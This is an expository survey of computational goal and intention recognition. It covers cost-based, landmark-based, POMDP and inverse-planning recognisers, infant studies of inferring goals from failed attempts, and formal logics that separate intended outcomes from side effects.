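Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six domains, with equal priors. For each problem they chose a hidden goal, generated a plan for it and gave the recogniser between 10% and 100% of the actions. They compared an exact planner with faster ones that may return suboptimal plans. The table gives the share of problems in which the hidden goal ranked first or tied for first.

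| Domain | Candidate goals | Exact planner, 10% seen | Exact planner, 50% seen | Fastest planner, 10% seen | Fastest planner, 50% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling words with blocks | 20 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Moving keys around a grid | 7.5 on average | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Computer intrusion | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delivering packages | 10 | 90% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
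| Student on a campus | 2 | 93% | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Preparing a meal | 3 | 88% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

The perfect score on the word problems with 10% of the actions is less impressive because on average six of the 20 words tied for first place. Computing exact costs for these problems took 20 to 35 minutes, compared with less than a minute using the fastest planner. Ramírez and Geffner conclude that the fastest planner's results are nearly as good. That is fair for the keys, the intrusions and the meals, but not for the words, where it never ranked the right one first with 10% of the actions. When the planner had four minutes per problem to improve its plans, it matched the exact results almost everywhere.

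These experiments are a limited test of the main improvement, tolerating agents that waste effort. The hidden plans were optimal in four of the domains. The agents followed suboptimal plans only in the campus and meal domains, which had two and three candidate goals respectively.

The intrusion domain shows another advantage over plan libraries. Its goals include combinations of up to three attacks on three servers, and the planner works out a single plan for each combination. Ramírez and Geffner point out that with a library, it isn't clear when separate plans for two goals can be combined. In the simple case of the hunter who cashes a check on the way to the woods, a recogniser with a domain model can treat "has cash and is in the woods" as one candidate goal.

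### Why the number of plans matters

Using one plan to represent many can distort the likelihood. Suppose a goal has four optimal plans and only one complies with the trace. If the agent is equally likely to choose any of the four, the likelihood should be 1/4. The formula gives 1/2 because it compares only the best complying plan with the best non-complying plan, and both are optimal.

The error can be much larger on a grid, where many routes have equal length. Masters and Sardina's *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* describes a grid with two optimal routes to one goal and 3,003 to another. The agent has reached a square that lies on some optimal routes to each goal. An agent heading for the first goal would be far more likely to pass through that square than one heading for the second, but the formula gives the two goals equal probability.

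A computer can count plans if it can sample enough of them. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) defines the likelihood as the share of sampled plans for the goal that begin with the observed actions, with some plans weighted more heavily than others. It aims to improve planners rather than recognisers. A planner has to choose which partial plan to extend next, and the paper's approach favours the ones that look most as if an agent intended them to reach the goal. Two methods based on this idea improved on leading planners.

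### How little of the trace the ranking uses

Masters and Sardina studied the formula in path planning, where the agent's actions are movements and its goal is a destination. They first replaced c(g, not O) with the cost of an optimal route to g, whether or not that route complies with the trace. The resulting difference is the one used in the 2009 test, and it is easier to compute. The two versions give the same Δ unless every optimal route to g complies with the trace. For example, if the agent can move only vertically and horizontally, and g is directly above its starting square, the only optimal route goes straight up. After the agent takes a few steps up, the simpler difference is zero and the original one is negative.

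Ramírez and Geffner had considered the simpler formula and rejected it because of such cases. They argued that upward steps are better evidence for a goal straight ahead than for goals to the left or right, which the agent could also reach by starting sideways. The argument is reasonable, but the case seems rare. It never arose in the 990 problems that Masters and Sardina generated from computer-game maps and room layouts. In the room layouts, when the agent's route was suboptimal, the original formula took 14 to 35 seconds per problem and the simpler one took 2 to 7.

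Their second result is more surprising: with the simpler formula, the ranking of the goals depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. The cheapest route that complies with the trace consists of a stretch from the start s through all the observed locations to the current location n, followed by an optimal route from n to the goal. If the first stretch costs L, then

Δ(g) = L + cost(n, g) − cost(s, g).

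L is the same for every goal, so it doesn't affect their order. With equal priors, the goals rank by cost(n, g) − cost(s, g), that is, by how much closer the agent has come to each one.

Masters and Sardina (2019) apply the result to airport security in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*. Suppose, with invented distances, that gate 1 is 100 metres from the entrance and gate 2 is 140 metres away. A passenger who entered there is standing 70 metres from gate 1 and 80 metres from gate 2. They have come 30 metres closer to gate 1 and 60 metres closer to gate 2, so gate 2 ranks first. Because the ranking doesn't depend on the route taken, the security system can compute it in advance for every spot in the terminal and watch only the spots where a sensitive gate ranks first.

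This saves a lot of computation, but it also shows how much evidence the method ignores. One passenger may have walked straight from the entrance to that spot, while another may have gone to gate 1, stayed for ten minutes and then walked away to the same spot. Most people would find the visit to gate 1 informative, but the method ranks the goals identically for both passengers. The original formula also ignores this difference, except in the rare cases where the two versions rank goals differently.

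The result relies on each observation revealing the agent's complete state, which in path planning is just its location. In other domains, the state usually includes more than the recogniser sees. A recogniser that sees an agent pick up block R may not know how the other blocks are arranged, but earlier actions can help it infer the arrangement.

### Agents that waste effort

The 2010 formula also makes a recogniser more confident when an agent seems to be wandering about, although it should become less confident. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proved that if the wasted effort adds the same amount to the cost difference of every goal, the probability of the leading goal goes up.

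Suppose that someone has so far followed one of several equally short routes to the bank, so Δ is 0 for the bank, but that this route is a two-minute detour for anyone going to the woods, so Δ is 2 for the woods. With β at 1, the likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.12, and the posterior for the bank is 81%. The person then walks in a circle for ten minutes. Δ becomes 10 for the bank and 12 for the woods, and the posterior for the bank rises to 88%. This happens because the likelihood formula adds 1 to e^(βΔ). Before the circle, adding 1 halves the likelihood of the bank but lowers that of the woods by only 12%, which reduces the posterior for the bank. After the circle, e^(βΔ) is so large for both goals that adding 1 makes almost no difference. If the likelihood is instead proportional to e^(−βΔ), the posterior for the bank is 88% both before and after the circle.

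To make confidence fall, Masters and Sardina also adjust β to the agent's behaviour. For each goal they divide the cost of an optimal plan by the cost of the cheapest plan that complies with the trace. The largest of these ratios measures how rational the agent looks. It is 1 if the trace fits an optimal plan for at least one goal, and it falls towards 0 as the trace becomes wasteful for all of them. They set β to this ratio raised to a chosen power. In one test, an agent zigzagged between three goals, and the leading goal had these probabilities at five points along its path:

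| Point | Leading goal | 2010 formula, β = 1 | Self-adjusting formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 2 | Third | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Second | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 4 | First | More than 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Third | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The two formulas always rank the goals in the same order, so the adjustment can't correct a wrong answer, only make the recogniser less sure of it. That is still useful because an observer can treat low confidence as a warning that the agent is confused, deceptive or working with different costs, or that its true goal may be missing from the list. A bank guard on the way to an unlisted bank will probably seem to be taking a wasteful route to every listed destination, and the ratio will fall. The warning fails if the bank lies just past a listed destination, because the guard then seems to be heading there efficiently.

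### Agents that cannot see everything

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the full state of the world and that the results of its actions are certain. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) drops both assumptions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that sees only part of the state and whose actions have uncertain results. The agent keeps a probability for each state the world might be in and updates these probabilities as it makes observations.

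In their example, an agent wants item A, item B or both, and searches three drawers. It knows these probabilities:

| Item | Drawer 1 | Drawer 2 | Drawer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The agent overlooks an item in an open drawer with probability 0.2. The recogniser observes it opening drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. Returning to drawer 1 would be pointless if the agent had searched it perfectly the first time, but it makes sense if the agent may have overlooked A. The probability that the agent's goal is A therefore rises from a prior of 0.4 to a posterior of 0.53. The probability that the goal is B falls from 0.4 to 0.31, and the probability that it is both items falls from 0.2 to 0.16.

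For each goal, the recogniser first uses a planner to calculate the expected cost of reaching the goal from any state of the agent's knowledge. It then simulates thousands of agents pursuing that goal. These agents usually choose the action with the lowest expected cost but sometimes choose another. The likelihood of the observed actions given the goal is the fraction of simulated runs that contain those actions in the same order. Because this estimate uses all the runs, it avoids the error that comes from using a single plan to represent many possible ones.

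Ramírez and Geffner tested the method with 10,000 simulated runs per goal. With 30% of the actions visible, the recogniser identified the true goal in 77% of the drawer problems and 73% of the problems in a kitchen with five possible dishes. With 70% visible, the figures were 93% and 95%. The simulated agents used exactly the same model as the recogniser, so the results don't show how well the method works when their models differ. If only the agent's initial beliefs are unknown, the recogniser can list several possible sets of them and infer the goal and the beliefs together. Ramírez and Geffner left more general mismatches to future work.

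### Recognition by landmarks

Some methods use a domain model without running a planner for each goal. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses landmarks, which are conditions that must hold at some point in every plan for a goal. To put block R on block E, for example, an agent must at some point be holding R while nothing is on E. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, but fast algorithms find many, and the recogniser needs to run them only once for each goal.

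The recogniser then checks which landmarks the agent has achieved. A landmark counts if it held at the start, or if it appears in the preconditions or effects of an observed action. The recogniser also counts any landmarks that must have come earlier, which fills some of the gaps in the trace. A goal usually consists of several conditions, and its score is the average completion of those conditions:

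score(g) = (1/n) × the sum, over the n conditions of g, of (landmarks achieved / all landmarks found).

Pereira and colleagues illustrate the score with the words RED, BED and SAD. The recogniser sees the agent lift E off A and put it on D. The four conditions of RED then have these landmarks:

| Condition | Landmarks achieved |
|---|---|
| Nothing is on R | 1 of 1 |
| R is on E | 1 of 3 |
| E is on D | 3 of 3 |
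| D is on the table | 1 of 3 |

RED scores (1 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/3) / 4, or about 0.67, compared with 0.58 for SAD and 0.54 for BED. It seems strange that SAD scores higher than BED when the agent has just put E on D, a step SAD doesn't require.

The second scoring formula gives less weight to landmarks that many goals share. A landmark shared by k candidate goals has a weight of 1/k, and a goal's score is the total weight of its achieved landmarks divided by the total weight of all its landmarks. Lifting E off A involves a landmark shared by all three words, so that landmark has a weight of 1/3. RED now scores 0.58, BED 0.42 and SAD 0.44. RED's lead over SAD has grown from 0.09 to 0.14, but SAD is still ahead of BED.

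Part of the reason is that landmarks count even if the agent did nothing to achieve them. Four of RED's ten landmarks hold in the opening arrangement, so the first formula gives it a score of 0.5 before the agent has moved. The score therefore combines what the agent has done with how close the goal was to completion at the start. The cost difference avoids this by comparing two plans that start from the initial state.

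Pereira and colleagues prove that if the recogniser sees every action and no candidate goal is part of another, the first formula always ranks the true goal first, possibly tied with others. Without the second condition, a recogniser watching a traveller will rank a town on the way above the real destination until the traveller has passed through the town. The score also never goes down, so if an agent builds half of RED and then takes it apart, RED's score stays the same.

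Landmarks have a clear advantage when an agent wastes effort, because every plan that achieves a goal, optimal or not, must include that goal's landmarks. In experiments on 15 domains, Pereira and colleagues found that their landmark-based methods were about as accurate as the leading planner-based ones, often more accurate, and substantially faster. A recogniser can also use landmarks to rule out unlikely goals before it runs a planner on the rest.

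### What the recogniser still needs

With a domain model, a recogniser doesn't need a list of plans, but it still needs a list of candidate goals. If robbing a bank is on the list, it can recognise a new way of doing so, but it can't recognise that an agent is guarding the bank unless that goal is listed too. This approach usually also assumes that the agent keeps a single goal throughout. Masters and Vered note that researchers explored changing goals in 2005, but that this work was not widely taken up.

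The recogniser also needs a correct domain model that the agent shares. As Masters and Vered explain, sharing a model lets the recogniser infer the agent's goal from what its own goal would be if it took the same actions. This misleads the recogniser if the agent has different abilities or assigns different costs to actions. Someone afraid of heights may walk ten minutes to the bank to avoid a bridge that would have got them there in eight. With the costs in the earlier example, the recogniser would take the detour as evidence that they were going to the woods.

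Cost-based methods also assume that the agent comes close to minimising those costs. The noise parameter allows for occasional detours, but only random ones. The person who is afraid of heights will avoid the bridge every time, so watching more of their walks will only raise the probability that the recogniser assigns to the wrong goal.

### When the domain model is wrong

According to Pereira, most recognition methods assume that the domain model is complete and correct. A small omission can have a large effect. Suppose someone needs an identity card to cash a check but has left it at home, and fetching it takes an extra six minutes. The recogniser observes the person going home. In a correct model, every plan for cashing the check includes this trip, so the likelihood of the trip given that goal is 1. If the model leaves out the need for a card, the trip looks like an unnecessary detour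 with a Δ of 6, and with β at 1 its likelihood is about 0.0025. This omission makes cashing the check look 400 times less probable relative to the other goals.

Pereira studied two kinds of imperfect model. In the first, the modeller knows where the gaps are and marks some preconditions and effects as merely possible. Ten such entries allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, complete models, so trying each one soon becomes impractical. Pereira instead extended the definition of a landmark to cover possible preconditions and effects, and adapted both scoring formulas. He tested the adapted methods by removing information from complete models. They were fast and, compared with the original landmark methods, accurate at most levels of incompleteness.

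In the second kind, a neural network learns from past observations how actions change the state, and the recogniser plans with the network's predictions. Pereira adapted cost-based recognition to these learned models for problems with continuous movement, such as navigation, and again reported good accuracy compared with existing methods. This approach is useful when no one has written a model of the agent's world, but the recogniser still needs a list of candidate goals and enough past observations to learn from.

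Even a correct model of the world can mislead the recogniser if the agent acts on false beliefs.

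## How can goals be inferred when the agent errs or is mistaken?

When someone reaches for a cup of coffee and knocks it over, nobody concludes that they wanted to spill it. In *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*, Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013) use this example to separate an action's purpose from its outcome. They argue that recognisers that match actions against a plan library can't account for failed attempts. Much of the work on erring agents therefore starts from how people infer what a failed attempt was meant to achieve.

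### How people see goals in movement

People attribute goals even to cardboard shapes. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap like a door. Of the 34 students asked to write down what happened, 33 described the actions of living beings, usually people, and one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Another 36 students were asked to treat the shapes as people. Of these, 97% described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and half thought that two men were fighting over a woman.

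Agreement among observers doesn't show that they are right, since the shapes in Heider and Simmel's film had no goals. Heider and Simmel asked what in the film produced the interpretations, not whether the interpretations were correct. Likewise, when a model closely matches human judgements, the match is evidence about how people reason, but little evidence about whether their conclusions are true.

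Infants can infer the goal of an action before they can perform it themselves. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) found that three-month-olds who can't yet reach for things can learn that someone else's reach is aimed at an object or a place.

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether 18-month-olds could infer a goal they never saw anyone achieve. In one demonstration, an adult tried to pull a toy dumbbell apart, but one hand slipped off the end each time. Forty children, in four groups of ten, then had 20 seconds with each of five toys.

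| What the child saw | Trials in which the child performed the target act, such as pulling the dumbbell apart |
|---|---|
| The adult succeeds | 76% |
| The adult tries and fails | 80% |
| The adult handles the toy without trying | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

Children who had seen only failures usually went straight to the target act. Meltzoff concludes that they understood what the adult meant to do. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suggest instead that the children may have learned how the toys work. Some infants saw each toy before and after the target act, but a screen hid the adult's actions. Others saw the toy's relevant parts placed side by side. Over the full 20 seconds, both groups performed the target act as often as infants who had watched failed attempts.

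Meltzoff's second experiment is harder to explain this way. A machine with pincers pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off, much as the adult's hand had done. Of the children who watched a person, 60% then pulled the toy apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine. If the children were learning only from the toy's movements, the two groups should have done about equally well. However, this experiment used one toy and one unfamiliar machine, so the children may have been responding to some other difference between the machine and a person.

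### Inverse planning

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed a mathematical model of how people infer an agent's goal from its actions. In inverse planning, the observer assumes that the agent plans more or less rationally and estimates how likely the observed actions would be under each possible goal. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to combine these likelihoods with the prior probability of each goal.

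This resembles the cost-based methods of Ramírez and Geffner, but those compare the costs of whole plans, whereas Baker and colleagues' agent makes a new choice, with some randomness, at every step. It usually picks the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from there. The likelihood of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

The observer also needs a prior over the kinds of goal an agent may have. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly turns and runs the other way. They compare three models, each of which explains her turn differently:

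- With a single fixed goal, she is simply taking an erratic route.
- With changing goals, she has changed her mind about where to go.
- With subgoals, she has finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and is now on her way to something else.

They also tested a simple heuristic, which assumes that the agent wants whatever it has most recently moved towards.

Baker and colleagues showed participants animated dots moving through mazes and told them the dots were intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations that paused along the way, and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, another 16 saw a longer stretch of each path and rated how likely the alien was to have had each goal in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien walk to the same goal several times and predicted its route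 from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Goal so far | Goal in retrospect | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic did almost as well as the best model because most of the paths pointed clearly to one goal. Their predictions differ when the agent's earlier path matters. In some mazes, an alien walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it. The shortest path to goal B went through the gap, so the detour was evidence for goal A. Past the wall, the alien's next steps fitted A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the inverse planning models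 predicted, while the heuristic predicted about equal ratings.

The third experiment shows when people treat a detour as deliberate. Enough invented subgoals can explain any path perfectly, so the subgoal model gives complicated goals a lower prior. A subgoal becomes the better explanation only when a detour is long or repeated. Participants judged the same way. They were most confident of a subgoal when the alien went out of its way to pass through the same square from several starting points, and mostly ignored a bend that an obstacle could explain.

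These results are good evidence that people reason roughly like inverse planners about simple mazes. They are weaker evidence that a single model could replace a human observer, because the changing-goals model performed best in the first two experiments and the subgoal model performed best in the third. An automatic recogniser would have to infer which kind of goal to expect.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

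The aliens knew their mazes perfectly. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka make a similar assumption in their model, which judges whether behaviour is intentional by how efficient it is.

To allow for false beliefs, the recogniser can infer the goal g and the belief b together:

P(g, b | O) ∝ P(O | g, b) × P(g) × P(b),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This simple version treats goals and beliefs as independent before the recogniser sees any actions. The likelihood now depends on what the agent would do if the world were as it believes, even if the world is different.

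Suppose a bank and a bakery stand side by side on a square. It is a public holiday, so the bank is closed, but the bakery is open. Someone walks to the square. They may want bread, or they may want to cash a check and wrongly believe the bank is open. In this example, the two goals have equal priors, and one person in ten has forgotten the holiday. People who want bread go to the square with probability 0.9, as do people who want cash and have forgotten the holiday. People who want cash but remember the holiday go with probability 0.01.

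The person then walks up to the bank and tries the door. This separates the explanations because the probability of doing so is 0.01 for someone who wants bread, 0.9 for someone who thinks the bank is open, and 0.1 for someone who knows it is closed but wants to make sure.

| Explanation | Before any action | After the walk | After trying the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants bread | 50% | 90% | 10% |
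| Wants cash, thinks the bank is open | 5% | 9% | 89% |
| Wants cash, knows the bank is closed | 45% | 1% | 1% |

A recogniser that assumes everyone remembers the holiday would still assign a 90% probability to the person having come for bread after they try the door, because the true explanation is missing from its list of possible explanations. The order of events also matters. If the person buys bread after finding the bank closed, the purchase is weak evidence that they came for bread, because a disappointed bank customer might buy some too.

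Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum published a model of joint inference in 2011, and Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues extended it in 2017. In one scene, a student looking for lunch can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides the other parking spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, finds a Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean one. The natural explanation is that the student wanted a third, Mexican truck and thought it might be there. The model infers the same, although the Mexican truck never appears and the student ends up at the Korean one.

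Allowing for false beliefs also makes it easier to fit too many goals to the same action. Someone walking into a bakery might want to catch a train and mistake the bakery for the station. The recogniser needs a prior that makes such beliefs improbable, and this prior can depend partly on what the agent has been able to see. A person who has just read a "closed" sign on the bank probably knows that it is closed.

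Children seem to understand false beliefs later than goals. In 1995 Meltzoff described a growing consensus that between the ages of about three and five, children come to see beliefs as interpretations of the world. In 2007 Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds look toward the place where a mistaken person will act before the person acts. Two of the original researchers took part in a later replication with 160 children, which found no evidence that the children anticipated the action at all.

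### Agents that plan only part of the way

An agent can also fail because it has not planned far enough ahead, even if all its beliefs are true. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again.

The agent starts with a goal and a random limit on how many possible states it will consider, 38 on average in the main experiments. It searches forward from its current state, favouring states that seem easy to reach and close to the goal. When it reaches the limit, it carries out the plan that leads to the last state it selected. It plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Its estimate of closeness can be crude. In a maze, for example, it may ignore walls and doors when estimating the distance to the goal.

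The recogniser infers the goal by simulating many such agents alongside the real one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the method Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS. It works as follows:

1. The recogniser creates a set of simulated agents, ten for each candidate goal in the main experiments. Each starts with the same weight and no plan.
2. At each time step, every simulated agent follows its current plan. Only agents whose plans have run out, or no longer fit the situation, have to search again.
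3. The recogniser compares each simulated agent's state with what it observes of the real one, and reduces the weight of agents that don't match.
4. If a few agents hold most of the weight, the recogniser replaces the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones.
5. In an optional step, it gives some agents a different goal, or makes them plan again from around the point where they diverged from the real agent. This can bring back a goal that it dropped too early.
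6. The posterior probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by agents with that goal.

Suppose there are ten simulated agents seeking each of three gems, blue, yellow and red, and the real agent steps left. If eight of the agents seeking the blue gem also stepped left, along with two seeking the yellow and none seeking the red, and observations are exact, there is now an 80% probability that the real agent is seeking the blue gem and a 20% probability that it is seeking the yellow.

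SIPS saves time by extending a simulated agent's plan only when the real agent has acted long enough to require it, instead of working out a complete plan for every goal.

### What a failed attempt reveals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate SIPS with mazes that contain three gems behind locked doors. Each key works only once. In one maze, an agent picks up a key, ignores a second key and unlocks a door. It then turns back to fetch the second key, which it needs for another door on the way to the blue gem. SIPS first infers that the yellow gem is the most likely goal, then switches to blue when the agent turns back.

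SIPS was compared with two other methods. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning computes the best action in every state for each goal and treats departures from it as random slips. After the agent turned back, this method still rated the yellow gem the most likely goal because it treated the return as a series of slips. An adaptation of Ramírez and Geffner's cost-based method was also slow to switch to the blue gem, because every plan for reaching it that matched the agent's observed actions was much longer than the best plan for reaching it.

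In another maze, the agent needs two more keys to reach the blue gem, but it walks past them and uses its only key on the first door, which puts the gem permanently out of reach. SIPS still identifies the blue gem as the goal. The mistake is evidence of that goal because an agent that wants the blue gem but plans only a short way ahead may well open the door to get closer, while one that wants another gem has little reason to waste its key there.

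The cost-based method cannot represent this failure because it assumes that the agent can still reach every goal. After the agent wasted its key, the method rated all three gems equally likely, although it had already ruled out the red one. In a similar maze, it inferred that the goal was the yellow gem because that was the only one the agent could still get. Inverse reinforcement learning inferred that the goal was the red gem in both mazes.

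SIPS's inferences from these traces were similar to people's. Over ten traces, six of them inefficient or failed, its probabilities correlated at 0.89 with average human ratings, compared with 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning. This was a small pilot study, with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

### Accuracy and running time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the methods on larger sets of traces from four domains. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three quarters of an inefficient trace, and its average computing time per step.

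| Domain | Candidate goals | SIPS | Cost-based method | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi carrying a passenger | 3 | 67%, 2.3 s | 100%, 7.7 s | 92%, 0.2 s |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 70%, 0.9 s | 83%, 3.1 s | 33%, 133 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 97%, 4.4 s | 100%, 39 s | 53%, 61 s |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 80%, 27 s | 100%, 330 s | 5%, 1,040 s |

Inverse reinforcement learning did well only in the taxi domain, which has 125 states. The other domains have roughly 100,000 or more, too many for the method to find a good action in each. A version that was given the states in the traces in advance was about as accurate as SIPS, but no real observer has that information.

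The cost-based method was the most accurate in every domain, even though the traces came from the same model of a short-sighted agent that SIPS uses. The main advantage of SIPS in this test is speed. The cost-based method takes five minutes per step, which is far too slow for helping someone while they are still acting. It looks like the better choice for analysing a recording afterwards, unless the agent may have failed irreversibly. Most of these domains don't allow such failures, so the evidence that SIPS handles them well comes from a few example mazes.

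SIPS also assumes a short, fixed list of final goals, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In 2024 Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues applied inverse planning to instructions as well as actions, so that an assistant could help people reach their goals.

### Knowing how the agent goes wrong

All these methods rely on a roughly correct model of the agent's mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested how rough it can be. Changing how long the simulated agents searched usually had a modest effect on accuracy, but changing how they estimated their distance from the goal could matter far more. In the word domain, SIPS ranked the true word first in 77% of cases when it assumed the distance estimate the agents used. This fell to 33% when it assumed they only counted the unfinished parts of the word, compared with 20% for guessing among the five words.

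SIPS did better with traces from five human volunteers. After three quarters of a trace, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of the gem problems and 73% of the word problems, although nobody had fitted the model to these people. People observing other people have a further advantage. They make mistakes like forgetting a holiday or running out of keys themselves, so they can guess which mistakes are likely.

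An observer can't separate an agent's errors from its goals by watching its behaviour unless they assume something about one or the other. This applies to unfamiliar machines, which may make mistakes that no person would. If a robot keeps driving into a glass door, a human observer may assume that it wants to get into the next room and can't see the glass. It may instead be doing what it learned to do, because its training rewarded contact with smooth surfaces. Watching it hit the door many more times won't show which explanation is right.

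## What must be shown before an outcome can be called intended?

The goal that best predicts an agent's actions may not be one the agent intends, even when the recogniser has accounted for the agent's beliefs and typical mistakes. Suppose a hunter walks into a bank with a rifle, cashes a check and frightens the clerk. If walking in with the rifle is the easiest way to bring about either outcome, "cash a check" and "frighten the clerk" predict the visit equally well. Calling one of these outcomes intended makes the further claim that the agent is committed to it and that it is a reason for what the agent does.

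### Intention as commitment

In the traditional philosophical view, an intention consists of desires and beliefs. In a simple version, someone intends to go hunting tomorrow if they want to go and believe that they will. A standard counterexample is a person who has just been insulted, wants to retaliate and, knowing their own temper, expects that they will. They are still making up their mind, so they don't yet intend to retaliate, even though they have the desire and the belief.

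For Bratman (1987), an intention involves a commitment and belongs to a partial plan that the agent fills in over time. Someone who intends to hunt on Saturday has settled what to do that day and won't reconsider unless something relevant changes. They must then work out details, such as how to get a licence, and rule out conflicting options, such as lunch in town. A person can want both the hunt and the lunch, but can't sensibly intend both. Malle and Knobe (2001) propose that ordinary people also distinguish intentions from desires partly by degree of commitment and partly by content, since a person can want a certain athlete to win but can intend only their own actions.

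Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990) puts Bratman's idea into formal logic. Its central concept is the persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for having it no longer applies. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing it was about to do it. This definition still relies on goals and beliefs, but adds a rule for when to give up a goal. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) instead treats intention as a basic attitude that can't be reduced to belief and desire.

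Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, stopping after a success is as much a sign of commitment as trying again after a failure. A robot that keeps driving into a glass door is persistent, but an observer who never sees it succeed can't tell what would count as success for it, or whether anything would.

### Outcomes that the agent foresees

In an example from Cohen and Levesque, someone goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled, knowing that it will hurt, but doesn't intend to be in pain. Commitment explains much of the difference between intending the filling and only expecting the pain. The patient would book another appointment if the dentist had to cancel, but wouldn't seek out pain if the filling turned out to be painless.

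It is surprisingly hard to write a logic that separates what an agent intends from the side effects. A logic has a side-effect problem if it implies that agents intend whatever follows from what they intend. *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* argues that Cohen and Levesque's logic solves only some of these problems. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that agents need not even intend everything they know to be equivalent to what they intend. In their example, a citizen pays her taxes to stay out of legal trouble, and the monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies. She knows that she pays her taxes if and only if her money goes to ceremonies, but she intends only to pay. Khaitovich and Özgün explain that she controls whether she pays but not how the monarch spends the money.

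But some side effects are unintended even though the agent can control them. The hunter has complete control over whether the clerk is frightened, since staying out of the bank would prevent it. To show that the hunter doesn't intend to frighten the clerk, one has to look at the hunter's reasons for going in.

### What if the outcome were certain anyway?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a counterfactual test for an agent's reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to act as it does if the outcome were certain to happen whatever it did.

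The precise version needs a causal model, which describes how actions and events affect one another, and a utility for each way things could turn out. Let U(a) be the expected utility of the chosen action a. Let U(a′, S) be the expected utility of an alternative a′ when the outcomes in the set S turn out as they would have under a. The agent intends to affect an outcome by doing a if the outcome belongs to some set S for which

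U(a) ≤ U(a′, S) for at least one alternative a′,

and no smaller part of S satisfies this condition. The alternatives come from a "reference set" that the modeller chooses.

Suppose the hunter has nowhere to leave the rifle and can either go into the bank or walk past. The cash is worth 10 units, going in subtracts 1, and the hunter is certain that going in will frighten the clerk. The table compares three hunters who feel differently about frightening the clerk.

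| Value of the fright to the hunter | Go in | Walk past | Walk past, clerk takes fright anyway | Walk past, cash arrives anyway | Walk past, both happen anyway | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (regrets it) | 7 | 0 | −2 | 10 | 8 | Cash |
| 0.5 (slightly enjoys it) | 9.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | Cash |
| 2 (enjoys it) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 | Cash and fright |

The first hunter would still go in if the clerk were going to be frightened anyway, because 7 is more than −2, but would walk past if the cash were going to arrive anyway, because 10 is more than 7. The cash is therefore intended and the fright is a side effect, even though it is certain and the hunter foresees it. The second hunter welcomes the fright but wouldn't go in for that alone, so it is still a side effect. The third would go in for either outcome alone, and would walk past only if both were going to happen anyway.

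The third case shows why the definition uses sets of outcomes. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. He would plant it to kill either one, so he would still plant it if one death were already certain. The definition requires the smallest possible set so that irrelevant outcomes aren't added to the real reasons.

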